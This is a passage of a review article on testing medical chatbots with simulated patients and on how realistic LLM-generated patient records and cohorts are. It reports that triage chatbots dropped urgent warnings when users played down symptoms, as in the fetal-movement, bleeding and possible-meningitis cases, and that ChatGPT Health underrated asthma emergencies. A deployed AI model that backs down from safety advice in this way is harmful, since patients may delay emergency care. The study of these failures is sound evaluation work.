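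However, the clinicians judged only 47% of the real conversations realistic. A simulator that seems more realistic than actual patients matches how clinicians expect patients to talk, which isn't the same as how patients talk. The pace of disclosure is better evidence, because the team measured it directly against the recorded visits.

Schlager and colleagues also gave each case seven personalities that were meant to differ visibly. Both clinicians and grading models could tell from the conversations which traits the team had set. In 25 of the 30 cases, the seven personalities varied more than those of an earlier simulator. The team then had several models play the doctor to test whether they noticed circumstances in a patient's life that should change the care. With the new simulator, the models' error rate came closest to the rate in the real visits. Earlier simulators made the test too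 easy because their patients volunteered the answer.

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) objects that the rule doesn't account for trust. A real patient may tell a kind doctor something she would keep from a rude one, however often the rude one asks. A test without this effect misses part of the benefit of a chatbot's good manners when it talks to frightened or embarrassed people.

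### An antidepressant aid and patients' vocabulary

In *Advancing AI Trustworthiness Through Patient Simulation*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) used such controls to find out which patients a chatbot serves badly. Their chatbot is a decision aid that asks people with depression about their medical history and then recommends an antidepressant. The team made 60 medical profiles using data on 58,446 people with major depression in the All of Us programme. Each profile has about eight facts, such as a diagnosis or a medicine, while a typical All of Us record has about 99.

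The team then varied how the patients talk. Three of the five linguistic profiles represent limited, functional and proficient health literacy, and the other two imitate the speech of people with depression and with illness anxiety, a persistent fear of being seriously ill. Three behavioural profiles make the patient cooperative, distracted or combative. Different combinations of profiles produced 500 conversations. Both the simulator and the decision aid ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

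For each question from the aid, the simulator picks the relevant facts from a numbered list, rewords them in the patient's style, then writes a reply with tags that link each phrase to its fact. For example, "individual psychotherapy" becomes "talked to someone". The program removes the tags before passing the reply to the aid but keeps them for scoring, so the team can trace any mistake to either the simulated patient or the aid.

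The decision aid has to turn the patient's words back into standard medical terms, so it searches a database for the closest matches. It did this much better for patients who already used medical language.

| Linguistic profile | Reading level (US school grade) | Correct term ranked first | Correct term in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited literacy | 3.6 | 47.6% | 71.5% |
| Functional literacy | 7.6 | 69.6% | 83.1% |
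| Proficient literacy | 11.9 | 81.9% | 85.2% |
| Depression | 4.5 | 62.0% | 79.5% |
| Illness anxiety | 8.1 | 63.7% | 77.9% |

The functional literacy group has many more distracted and combative conversations than the other groups, so the fairest comparison is between limited and proficient literacy. Like the matching, the recommendations were worse with limited literacy. Among cooperative patients, the aid's F1 score (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) was 0.73 with proficient literacy and 0.48 with limited literacy.

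Part of this drop comes from information the patient never gave. The instructions for limited literacy call for slang and vague quantities, and the example reply mentions a morning pill "for my nerves". No program can determine from those words whether the pill is fluoxetine or sertraline. The aid could still ask the patient to read the name off the box, so the result is better evidence of a weakness in its questions than of a failure to understand plain speech. Shawon and colleagues haven't yet compared their simulated patients with real ones but plan a trial to do so.

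### How far to trust a grading model

The comparison also depends on the simulator keeping the medical facts the same while it changes the wording. Shawon and colleagues had a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, check 8,210 medical concepts in the simulated patients' replies. It labelled 96.6% of them accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported, meaning the profile didn't contain them. Distracted patients were the exception, with about 10% of their medical concepts unsupported, so the instruction to ramble also led the simulator to invent medical details.

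To find out whether the grader could be trusted, a nurse practitioner and an annotator with a psychology degree labelled 1,786 concepts as well. Simple agreement between graders can mislead when nearly everything is accurate, so the team reported Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two graders each call 90% of facts accurate, they would agree on 82% by chance, so agreement on 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. The grading model and the humans reached a kappa of 0.78, slightly above the 0.73 between the two humans.

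The team had also planted 292 errors, each replacing a fact with a similar but wrong one, such as "prediabetes" for "diabetes". On these, kappa fell to 0.24 between model and humans and to 0.30 between the humans. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases belong in one category, as they do here, but a simpler measure of agreement also fell, from 0.93 to 0.77. The 96.6% figure is therefore good evidence that the simulator seldom departs from the profile, but weaker evidence that it gets fine distinctions right, which in Joan's case could include whether her glipizide dose is 5 mg or 10 mg.

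Judging whether a patient seems real is even harder. Because a model may favour its own writing, Sabour and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade simulators that mostly ran on GPT-4o. They still did not claim that its realism ratings were valid, because earlier studies had found that grading models sometimes rank simulators in the opposite order from experts.

### Triage chatbots that back down

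Simulated patients can also push back, which is rare in written test questions. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that people use on WhatsApp. One advises South African teachers and parents about children's hearing, one coaches Kenyan women with diabetes or at risk of it, and one screens people in India for a breathing-exercise programme. Some of the paper's authors work for the organisations that run these chatbots.

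Each simulated user combines a persona with a scenario. The persona stays the same across conversations and includes language, money and attitude. For example, one persona can eat only what the workplace canteen serves, and another wants the quick weight loss promised on social media. The scenario is the problem the user raises in a particular conversation, such as a child with an ear infection who now has a fever and a stiff neck. Local experts compared the personas and scenarios with samples of real conversations. The team had to write resistance into the scenarios because simulated users are unrealistically cooperative by default.

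Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the users' messages. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, but ended sooner if the chatbot handed over to a human or the user was satisfied. The team tested two versions of each chatbot, one running on MedGemma, Google's open medical model, and the other on ChatGPT or Claude. The conversations totaled more than 5,000 turns over several rounds of testing.

The chatbots usually recognised an emergency at first, then stopped treating it as one when the user played it down. A woman 32 weeks pregnant said her baby was moving less, and the chatbot told her to get urgent help. She replied that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. By the fourth turn the chatbot agreed that this "can be normal". Another woman, bleeding at 18 weeks, suggested that sex had caused it. The chatbot said that light spotting was usually not a problem and closed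 the conversation at turn nine, so a five-turn test would have missed this.

At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its warning in only two of the nine scenarios in which the user minimised the symptoms. After the team changed it, both versions kept to the warning in all nine. Some faults were in the software around the model, so a better prompt couldn't fix them. In one case, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, and the program ended the session when the user politely replied.

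The improvement is hard to measure exactly. Until the fourth round in Kenya, all the simulated users shared one WhatsApp contact, and the chatbot carried its memory of each user over to the next. The team noticed the problem when the chatbot addressed a farmer as a new mother. Mittal and colleagues advise caution with the Kenyan scores from before that round. They also added scenarios as they found failures, so a score of 95% in the last round and one of 40% in the first come from different tests. Because they used these scenarios to repair the chatbots, new scenarios would better show whether the repairs work more generally.

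The transcripts were more informative than the overall scores. In South Africa, the safety score started near its maximum, yet one chatbot told a mother that her child's possible meningitis might be clearing up. After the repairs, it refused seven times to say that she could wait until morning, but it still sent her only to a "clinic or pharmacy soon". Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did the grading in this study, although clinicians reviewed the findings.

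### Changing one trait at a time

The chatbot might treat Joan differently if she were Black, or if her daughter had told her not to worry. Paired profiles can answer such questions. The developer makes two profiles that are the same except for one trait, runs both and compares the results:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_{i,A} - y_{i,B}\right)$$

Here $y_{i,A}$ is the result for patient $i$ with the trait, $y_{i,B}$ is the result without it, and $n$ is the number of pairs. Each patient is compared with herself, so differences in illness or age cancel out. Shawon and colleagues used this principle when they combined each of 60 medical profiles with five ways of speaking.

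A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so one run per profile isn't enough. In a study of nursing care, GPT-4 wrote 9,600 care plans for 96 profiles, an average of 100 each. That many runs can help a developer tell a consistent difference between profiles from a chance one. The developer must still judge whether the difference is a fault. A chatbot should give the same advice whether Joan is Black or white, but it has good reason to be more careful if she lives alone.

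*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four traits at once. ChatGPT Health is a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The team wrote 60 short cases and varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as a lack of insurance, and whether the message included an opinion from family or friends, such as reassurance that the symptoms were minor. Each trait had two options, so every case had 16 versions, which gave 960 answers in total.

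Only the opinion of family or friends had a clear effect. In cases where doctors would accept either of two levels of urgency, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when that opinion was included. The test could not rule out an effect of race. ChatGPT Health rated the problem less urgent than it should have in 17.0% of answers to Black patients and 14.3% of answers to white patients, and the data are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points. In one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it underrated the emergency for four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 28% of such comparisons.

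One of the journal's reviewers pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that 960 answers are less evidence than they seem. If changing the patient's race or sex hardly affects the answer, the 16 versions are close to 16 repeats of the same case.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues became known instead for reporting that, in 33 of 64 answers to emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone straight to an emergency department. Those 64 answers came from four cases covering two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, the service made no such error in 128 answers.

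The service received each of these cases whole in a single prompt, without a conversation with the patient. The prompt came with instructions to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), using only the information in the message, even if the service would normally ask a question. A reviewer objected that real patients don't write like this and suggested letting the service answer freely, then sorting its answers into the four levels.

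Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the lettered answer choices. They replied that fixed choices make the results reproducible and leave less room for interpretation, but listed the format among the study's limitations. They also argued that the service was unlikely to do better with real patients' muddled messages, because the test cases gave it clear and complete information.

Because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested these arguments on other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They began with 17 cases of their own, and the results supported the critics. Five models did 6.4 percentage points better with patient-style messages and free-text answers than with the exam format. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts when it had to pick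 a letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models got the case right every time in both formats.

They then ran the original 60 cases, without the added variations, through six models. A doctor checked that the patient-style versions kept the same facts and urgency. This time free answers did slightly worse overall.

| Message and answer format | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies underrated |
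|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

The patient's natural wording made little difference to the error rate. The same message produced errors in 50% of cases when the models could answer freely, but only 21% when they had to choose a letter, so the 50% supports Ramaswamy and colleagues less than it first appears to. Every free answer counted as an error had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no letter for same-day care, which falls between C (within 24 to 48 hours) and D (now), and the grading models scored it as C.

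Whether that is fair depends on the patient. Same-day care is much safer than care in two days, but someone about to stop breathing can't wait until the afternoon. The grading was also uncertain. The team chose 24 answers, many of them picked for their difficulty, and its two grading models agreed on only 13. A doctor rated 23 of the answers and judged 20 of them clinically safe.

The 51.6% figure therefore describes two illnesses and one way of asking, not the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. The asthma failure is still serious because the service identified a warning sign of failing breathing and explained it away. In the free-answer format, 60% of the other models' answers made the urgency depend on something the patient was to check or report. Neither team let the patient reply, as a patient simulator is designed to do.

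## Whether the clinical facts and numbers match real patients

The scorer uses the profile as an answer key, so a mistake in the profile can make the chatbot's score wrong. In a set of 1,000 profiles that includes Joan Hale's, record fidelity can fail at three levels. First, a single variable can be wrong across the set, for example if too many of the patients have diabetes. Second, variables can be combined wrongly. The set may have the right number of patients with diabetes and the right number taking glipizide, but the patients taking glipizide may not be the ones with diabetes. Third, an individual profile can make no medical sense, for example if Joan's lists her glipizide dose as 500 mg instead of 5 mg.

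Developers check these levels unevenly. Of the 59 biomedical studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed, 44% had people assess the synthetic data or the results, and 14% had a language model do so. Only 27% measured properties of the synthetic data, such as their distance from real data.

### One variable at a time

The simplest check is to compare the profiles' averages and percentages with those of real patients. Researchers usually run a significance test and count a p-value above 0.05 as a match. This is a poor rule because the p-value depends on the number of profiles as well as on the size of the error. If 12% of real patients have diabetes, a set of 50 profiles would pass even if 20% had it, while a set of 6,000 would fail if 13% did.

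Averages can also hide a wrong mix. If half the patients are 20 and half are 80, their average age is 50. A measure such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore compares the whole distribution:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\tfrac12(P_i+Q_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of real patients in category $i$, $Q_i$ is the share of profiles in it, and $M_i$ is the average of the two. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 10% of real patients have diabetes, a set of profiles with 12% gets 0.0007 and a set with 50% gets 0.15.

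Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues used this measure on two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026). They asked each model to generate answers from adults in Colorado and Mississippi to 14 questions from a large US health survey. They named the survey in the prompt and asked for realistic distributions, but gave no statistics. The average divergence was almost zero for sex, 0.009 for exercise, 0.049 for heart disease, 0.054 for diabetes and 0.129 for health insurance. Both models generated too few people without insurance, so a tester using these data would have too few profiles to check what a chatbot tells people who can't afford a doctor.

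### Right totals, wrong patients

Synthetic profiles can match the real total for each trait and still combine the traits unrealistically. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 12% of real patients have diabetes and 9% take metformin, a common diabetes drug. A set of 1,000 profiles matches both rates, with 120 people who have diabetes and 90 who take metformin. But if the model assigned the two traits independently, only about 11 of the 90 people taking metformin would have diabetes (1,000 × 0.12 × 0.09).

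| Patients per 1,000 | Real (made-up) | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and metformin | 85 | 11 |
| Metformin only | 5 | 79 |
| Diabetes only | 35 | 109 |
| Neither | 875 | 801 |

Of the 90 metformin users, 79 have no diabetes. A comparison of single variables gives this set a perfect score. The error appears only in a measure of how the two traits go together, such as the correlation:

$$\phi=\frac{p_{AB}-p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

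Here $p_A$ is the share with diabetes, $p_B$ the share on metformin and $p_{AB}$ the share with both. The correlation is 0.80 in the real patients and 0 in the profiles, so the correlation difference is 0.80. With many variables, researchers average this difference over all pairs.

Another method is to train a classifier, a program that learns to predict one variable from others, on the synthetic data and test it on real patients. In the profiles, 12% of people have diabetes whether or not they take metformin, so the classifier learns to ignore the drug. It then does badly on real patients, where 94% of metformin users have diabetes. Its score has to be compared with that of the same classifier trained on real data. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that baseline and the reverse test, in which a classifier trained on real data is tested on synthetic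 patients.

Researchers can also train a classifier to tell synthetic records from real ones. In *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026), two neural generators, MedGAN and CorGAN, closely matched how often each item occurs in real records, yet a classifier identified their records as synthetic with high accuracy. Synthea has a similar weakness. The combinations of traits in *PySynthea* (2026), a rewrite of Synthea in another programming language, don't reproduce those of any particular group of real patients.

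### GPT-4o and the surgical database

In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (early 2025), Barr, Quan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a table of 6,166 surgical patients, once without statistics about real patients and once with them. They compared the results with VitalDB, a public database of operations at Seoul National University Hospital.

When the prompt described 13 columns in words, without statistics, only two passed the statistical tests. These were sex and the case number, which simply counts from 1 to 6,166. Half of the invented patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of the real ones, and half had a blood transfusion, compared with 5%. The invented patients weighed 97 kg on average, compared with 62 kg for the real ones.

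These errors are probably weak evidence of what GPT-4o knows about surgery. The weights ranged from 45 to 149 kg, with an average at the midpoint. Age, height, operating time and length of stay also had averages almost exactly at the midpoints of their ranges, and the yes-or-no columns were split nearly 50:50. A short program that picks values evenly between two limits would produce this pattern, and ChatGPT can write and run such a program to fill a spreadsheet. A developer who has the model write patients one at a time would get different errors.

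When the prompt included VitalDB's own averages, standard deviations, ranges and percentages, 12 of the 13 columns matched, again including the case number. This shows that GPT-4o can follow a specification, which is useful to a developer who has the right statistics, but it is not evidence that the model can supply those statistics itself.

The column that failed was body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). The prompt gave no figures for it and told GPT-4o to calculate it for each patient. The average was 23.6 instead of 23.3, a gap too small to matter to a doctor, but the published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 5.2, compared with 3.6 in the real patients. GPT-4o very likely drew height and weight independently, which would give an average of 23.6 and a standard deviation of about 5. In a table made that way, patients of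 185 cm weigh no more on average than patients of 150 cm, and there are too many very thin and very heavy people. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test relationships between columns.

### A correlation written into the prompt

Three of the same researchers tested one relationship between variables, but they also put it in the prompt. Barr, Guo and Sezgin (2025), in *Zero-Shot Generation of Synthetic Neurosurgical Data with Large Language Models*, used the records of 139 people aged 65 or over who had brain surgery in Milan. They gave GPT-4o the averages and percentages for 12 variables, along with the correlation of 0.57 between the severity of complications and whether the patient left hospital less able to function than before. GPT-4o produced ten datasets of 139 patients and a larger one of 1,390. For comparison, the team trained CTGAN, a generative adversarial network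 for tables, on the 139 real records.

GPT-4o matched the percentages better than CTGAN, with an average score of 0.95 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect. This is unsurprising, because GPT-4o had the percentages in its prompt, while CTGAN had to learn them from 139 rows. In the enlarged datasets, CTGAN matched the distributions of the numerical columns better (0.93 against 0.89).

The ten datasets came from the same prompt, but their correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.77. The software's similarity score understates the mismatch with real data because it halves the difference between the real and synthetic correlations, then subtracts the result from 1. The dataset with a correlation of 0.18 therefore scored 0.805, and one with no correlation at all would have scored about 0.72. A developer who uses this method should generate several datasets and check each one.

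The team then trained a classifier on each enlarged dataset and used it to predict which of the real patients had lost function. The F1 score was 0.706 with GPT-4o's data and 0.705 with CTGAN's. The other published figures imply that 40 of the 139 patients had lost function. The classifier trained on GPT-4o's data correctly identified 36 of them and wrongly flagged 26 other patients, while the one trained on CTGAN's data identified 37 and wrongly flagged 28.

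Several choices make these scores hard to interpret. The team picked the cut-off that worked best on the same real patients, so both scores are probably too high. CTGAN had trained on those patients, and GPT-4o's prompt included the strongest correlation with the outcome, so both generators already had information about them. The team also didn't compare the results with a classifier trained on real records. The near-tie suggests that a good statistical summary can be about as useful as 139 real rows, at least for this prediction.

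### Longer records

In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 rows of real patient data to imitate instead of a summary. The rows came from eICU, a database of stays in US intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. A classifier trained on the synthetic rows predicted which real patients had died in intensive care.

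The team measured success by the AUC, the chance that the classifier assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Variables per record | Synthetic records | AUC on real patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.53 |
| 83 | 1,000 | 0.48 to 0.62, depending on the prompt |

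The classifier did little better than guessing with 20 variables, even though extra variables should give it more to work with. Gemini and Claude models also did best with ten variables. Going from ten variables to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, so the model has many more relationships to get right.

Better prompts brought individual variables closer to real patient data but did not improve predictions. With all 83 variables, a prompt that generated patients separately by sex and race had half the average distance from the real distributions that a plain prompt had. The AUC for predictions was 0.51 with the group prompt and 0.54 with the plain one. The variables that matched real data least well were blood tests of the liver, kidneys and clotting. Most people's results on these tests are near normal and a few are extremely high, a pattern that a model can easily miss in a small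 sample of rows.

Lin and colleagues conclude that such synthetic records generalise poorly across hospitals, but they didn't test this directly because they pooled the real patients from all the hospitals. Scoring the classifier separately at each hospital would show whether the records suit some hospitals better than others.

Medical reference works can partly replace real data. In *Knowledge-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Zero-Shot Psychiatric Data*, Jakobsen, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had Mistral 7B, a small open model, answer questionnaires on six anxiety disorders as invented patients, and compared its answers with those of 564 adults. Adding passages from two diagnostic manuals to the prompt improved the match. For social anxiety, Mistral with the manuals reproduced the links between pairs of answers better than CTGAN, a model trained on the real answers. CTGAN matched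 single answers much more closely, with a divergence of 0.02 compared with Mistral's 0.09. For generalised anxiety, Mistral's answers without the manuals were about as far from real people's (0.173) as random answers were (0.174).

### Believable patients in a false population

Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, checked single cases and the whole population in the same data. Four low-cost models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7) filled in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire as people of 120 different backgrounds. The PHQ-8 scores eight symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total of up to 24. The prompt asked for answers based on how common the symptoms are among people of that background. Keough compared the 28,800 responses with a US national health survey.

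Individually, the synthetic patients were believable. A diagnosis of depression requires low mood or loss of interest, and 97.3% of the responses with raised scores included at least one of the two. This is a weak test, since about 90% would pass by chance alone.

As a population, the simulated patients were far too depressed. Their average depression scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could compare with real people, and 18.2% of them reached the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of US adults. The survey data on real people are from 2005 to 2018, and depression has become more common since. When the simulated scores are compared with figures from 2021 to 2023, the gap is about a point smaller but remains in every group.

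A doctor can find every profile believable even when the set doesn't match the real population, because a believable patient only has to be possible. Someone who sleeps badly, feels tired and has been low for two weeks might score 7 on a depression questionnaire, and there are many such people. If a model writes that patient wherever the real population has someone who scores 3, the doctor may find no mistake in any profile, but the set will have too many patients who score 7 and too few who score 3.

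Statistical checks on a questionnaire can miss the problem too. The Peruvian researchers Villarreal-Zegarra and Bellido-Boza (2026) tested simulated answers to the PHQ-8 and two similar questionnaires. As Keough reports, they found high internal consistency, meaning that answers to the different questions rise and fall together. They also found a good fit to a factor model, which assumes that a hidden trait such as depression drives all the answers. A common measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha:

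$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of questions, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to question $i$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total score. Adding half a point to every answer on the PHQ-8 would raise everyone's total by four points without changing any variance, so alpha would stay the same. Stereotyped patients can raise alpha. If a model gives everyone with depression the full set of symptoms, the answers agree more closely than those of real people, who may sleep badly but eat well.

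A high alpha can therefore occur alongside the inflated scores Keough found. Keough also fitted a factor model to each demographic group separately, and whether it fit depended on which language model had written the answers. The pattern of symptoms is also wrong in some groups, so a developer can't correct the data by subtracting a few points from every score.

None of these studies used the flagship models of 2026, which may reproduce the frequencies more accurately. Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, the newest models Keough tested, both date from December 2025.

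### What expert reviewers can catch

*ChatCLIDS* (Yao, Chafekar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a chatbot playing a nurse can persuade people with type 1 diabetes to try an automated insulin pump. A physician and a diabetes nurse used online posts and medical guidelines to define the patients' traits and reasons for hesitating, and an algorithm combined these into profiles. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled profiles reasonable and representative of real cases. Given the sample size, up to about 5% of all the profiles could still be unreasonable.

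The reviewers could judge whether such a patient might exist, but "representative" also implies that the frequencies match those in real patients. The published template randomly picks up to three reasons for hesitating and up to three social or economic problems. If the picks are independent, well-off patients worry about the cost of a pump as often as poor ones. A reviewer would still accept a well-off patient who worries about cost, because some do.

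Doctors sometimes prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, so a reviewer may reasonably accept a profile of a woman who takes it and has no diabetes. But the same reviewer would object at once to a table showing that 79 of 90 metformin users have no diabetes. Developers could therefore show clinicians such tables for the most important pairs of traits, as well as a sample of profiles.

Reviewers are much better at finding errors within a single case, which population statistics can miss. In *Almost Clinical* (2026), Sharoff, Baker and colleagues found that synthetic mental-health records were coherent and used suitable terminology, but described some medicines and diagnostic procedures inaccurately. A wrong dose is easy to overlook in a well-written profile, so reviewers need to know the drugs involved.

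Longer records are harder to review because all of a patient's notes have to agree. A team at NHS England produced 70 synthetic patients with 20 to 50 notes each (*A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, 2026). A reviewer has to compare each patient's notes to notice, for example, that an allergy in one is missing from the next. The choice of model may help. In *SynthAgent* (2026), which simulates people with obesity and mental illness, GPT-5 did better than Claude 4.5 Sonnet on medical history and the timeline of the disease, although the two were equal in overall quality.

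### Which errors change a chatbot's score

Errors in the facts that determine the right answer do the most harm. If Joan's profile replaces glipizide with a drug that seldom causes low blood sugar, a chatbot that urgently warns her against a second tablet may lose marks for being too cautious. The tester should correct or discard such a profile, even if the rest of the set matches real patients well.

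Wrong links between facts penalise good reasoning. A chatbot that asks about diabetes when a patient takes metformin is doing what a doctor would do, but in the example set, assuming diabetes would be wrong for 79 of 90 patients. A chatbot that draws no conclusions from a patient's medicines would avoid this mistake and could score higher.

Wrong totals are easier to repair. Suppose a chatbot gives safe advice to 95% of patients without diabetes and 70% of those with it. If 10% of the patients have diabetes, as in VitalDB, its overall score is 92.5%. If half have it, as in GPT-4o's unaided table, the score falls to 82.5%, although the chatbot is the same. The tester can correct this by weighting the groups:

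$$S=\sum_g w_g\,s_g$$

Here $s_g$ is the chatbot's score in group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of real patients. The correction works only if the patients within each group are realistic. Errors in age, sex and ethnicity can also distort a total.

Uncorrected totals are especially misleading for chatbots that screen for an illness. Suppose a chatbot detects 85% of people who need treatment for depression and correctly clears 85% of those who don't. If 18.2% of people need treatment, as among Keough's simulated patients, 56% of those it flags will need treatment. At the real rate of 7.5%, only 31% will. A clinic that planned its staffing from the simulation would be unprepared for the number of false alarms.

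Some differences, even large ones, are harmless. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) builds its patients from medical exam questions, and 9.3% of their diagnoses fall in the chapter for check-ups and other routine contacts, compared with 56.8% in a Synthea population. The paper presents these patients as a test and doesn't claim that they represent a population. The smaller share of routine contacts hardly matters for testing a chatbot that answers difficult medical questions. The links between illnesses do matter for that purpose, and they are still present. An average body mass index that is 0.3 too high would also change almost none of a chatbot's advice.

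Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the sample. Keough found no severe depression in 14,400 responses, so a test built on those responses could not measure how a chatbot treats the people who most need help.

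## Who is missing or stereotyped in the generated population

Keough's data included almost no people with severe depression, who are a small group. An unsteered prompt, which specifies no patient traits, can leave out much larger groups.

### Two GPT models and the UK census

*Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O’Malley, 2025) compared AI-generated UK patients with the 2021 census of England and Wales. The researchers asked two OpenAI models for 250 patients each: GPT-3.5 Turbo, in its January 2024 version, and GPT-4o mini from July 2024, which the paper calls GPT-4-mini.

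| | Census | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 or over | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest five-year age group | 50–54 or 30–34 (7% each) | 35–39 (59%) | 45–49 (71%) |
| Male | 49% | 64.7% | 92.8% |
| Different full names | not counted | 104 | 9 |

The oldest patient generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo was 47 and the oldest generated by GPT-4o mini was 56, so neither set includes anyone near Joan Hale's age. More than half of the real population falls outside the age range the models produced. GPT-4o mini gave 186 of its 250 patients the first name John and 211 the surname Smith.

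The ages are the most reliable of these results because they appeared in the models' output. Veenhuizen and O'Malley inferred sex from first names and left out nine patients whose names could be male or female. They estimated ethnicity with a program that uses census data to calculate how likely a person with a given name is to belong to each of 11 ethnic groups. By this estimate, 74.4% of the GPT-3.5 Turbo patients were White British, the same as the census share, and none were Black or Asian, compared with 12.7% of the population. But the models' output never included ethnicity, and many Black people in Britain have names that are also common among white people, so the estimate shows only that names typical of Black and Asian groups were missing. The nine names from GPT-4o mini were too few for the program to give an estimate.

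### Measuring the skew by disease

A census is the wrong comparison for a set of patients who all have one disease, because many diseases are more common in one sex or ethnic group. Researchers can instead compare each group's share with its share among real patients who have that disease. The result is the statistical parity difference (SPD):

$$\text{SPD}=P_{\text{generated}}-P_{\text{real}}$$

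In a 2025 audit, researchers used this measure on 140,000 synthetic health records. Seven open models each wrote 1,000 records for each of 20 diseases, from ten prompts that named the disease but no patient traits. Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, made 95.7% of its patients with high blood pressure male. Men make up 52.2% of people with high blood pressure in the United States, so the SPD is +43.5 percentage points.

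The skew was usually stronger in larger models, most clearly across three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

| Disease and majority sex | Real share | Qwen-1.8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, men | 52.2% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| Colon cancer, men | 57.1% | 52.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
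| Rheumatoid arthritis, women | 74.1% | 69.4% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| Major depression, women | 63.3% | 67.0% | 86.4% | 98.5% |

This is no reason to choose the smallest model, because more than a third of its records were unusable, for example because they omitted the patient's sex or race. The trend with size was also not statistically significant, and it has exceptions. Yi-34B, the largest model in the audit, made 77.7% of its multiple sclerosis patients women, close to the real figure of 75.8%, while the smaller Yi-6B was further off.

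Hispanic patients were under-represented by 11.9 percentage points on average, and by at least 9.5 points in every model. Some records gave no race, which lowers every group's share, but nearly all of Yi-34B's records gave one, and Hispanic patients were still under-represented by 13 points.

The average difference for Black patients was close to zero (+1.1), but only because large errors cancelled out. Black people make up 14.7% of real patients with high blood pressure, but 77.2% of those generated by Yi-34B and 1.1% of those generated by Yi-6B. Averaging the absolute differences would prevent this cancellation.

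The audit called a group under-represented if its SPD was below −10 points. This rule can't detect when a small group is missing. Indian people make up 3.1% of the census population, so a set with no Indian patients has an SPD of only −3.1 for that group. Dividing the generated share by the real share avoids this problem, because the result is 0 for any missing group, whatever its size.

### Repeats on newer models

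In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier GPT-4 test with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from January 2025 that reason at length before they answer. They used the models to generate 36,000 short cases covering 18 conditions and told them that the patients lived in the United States.

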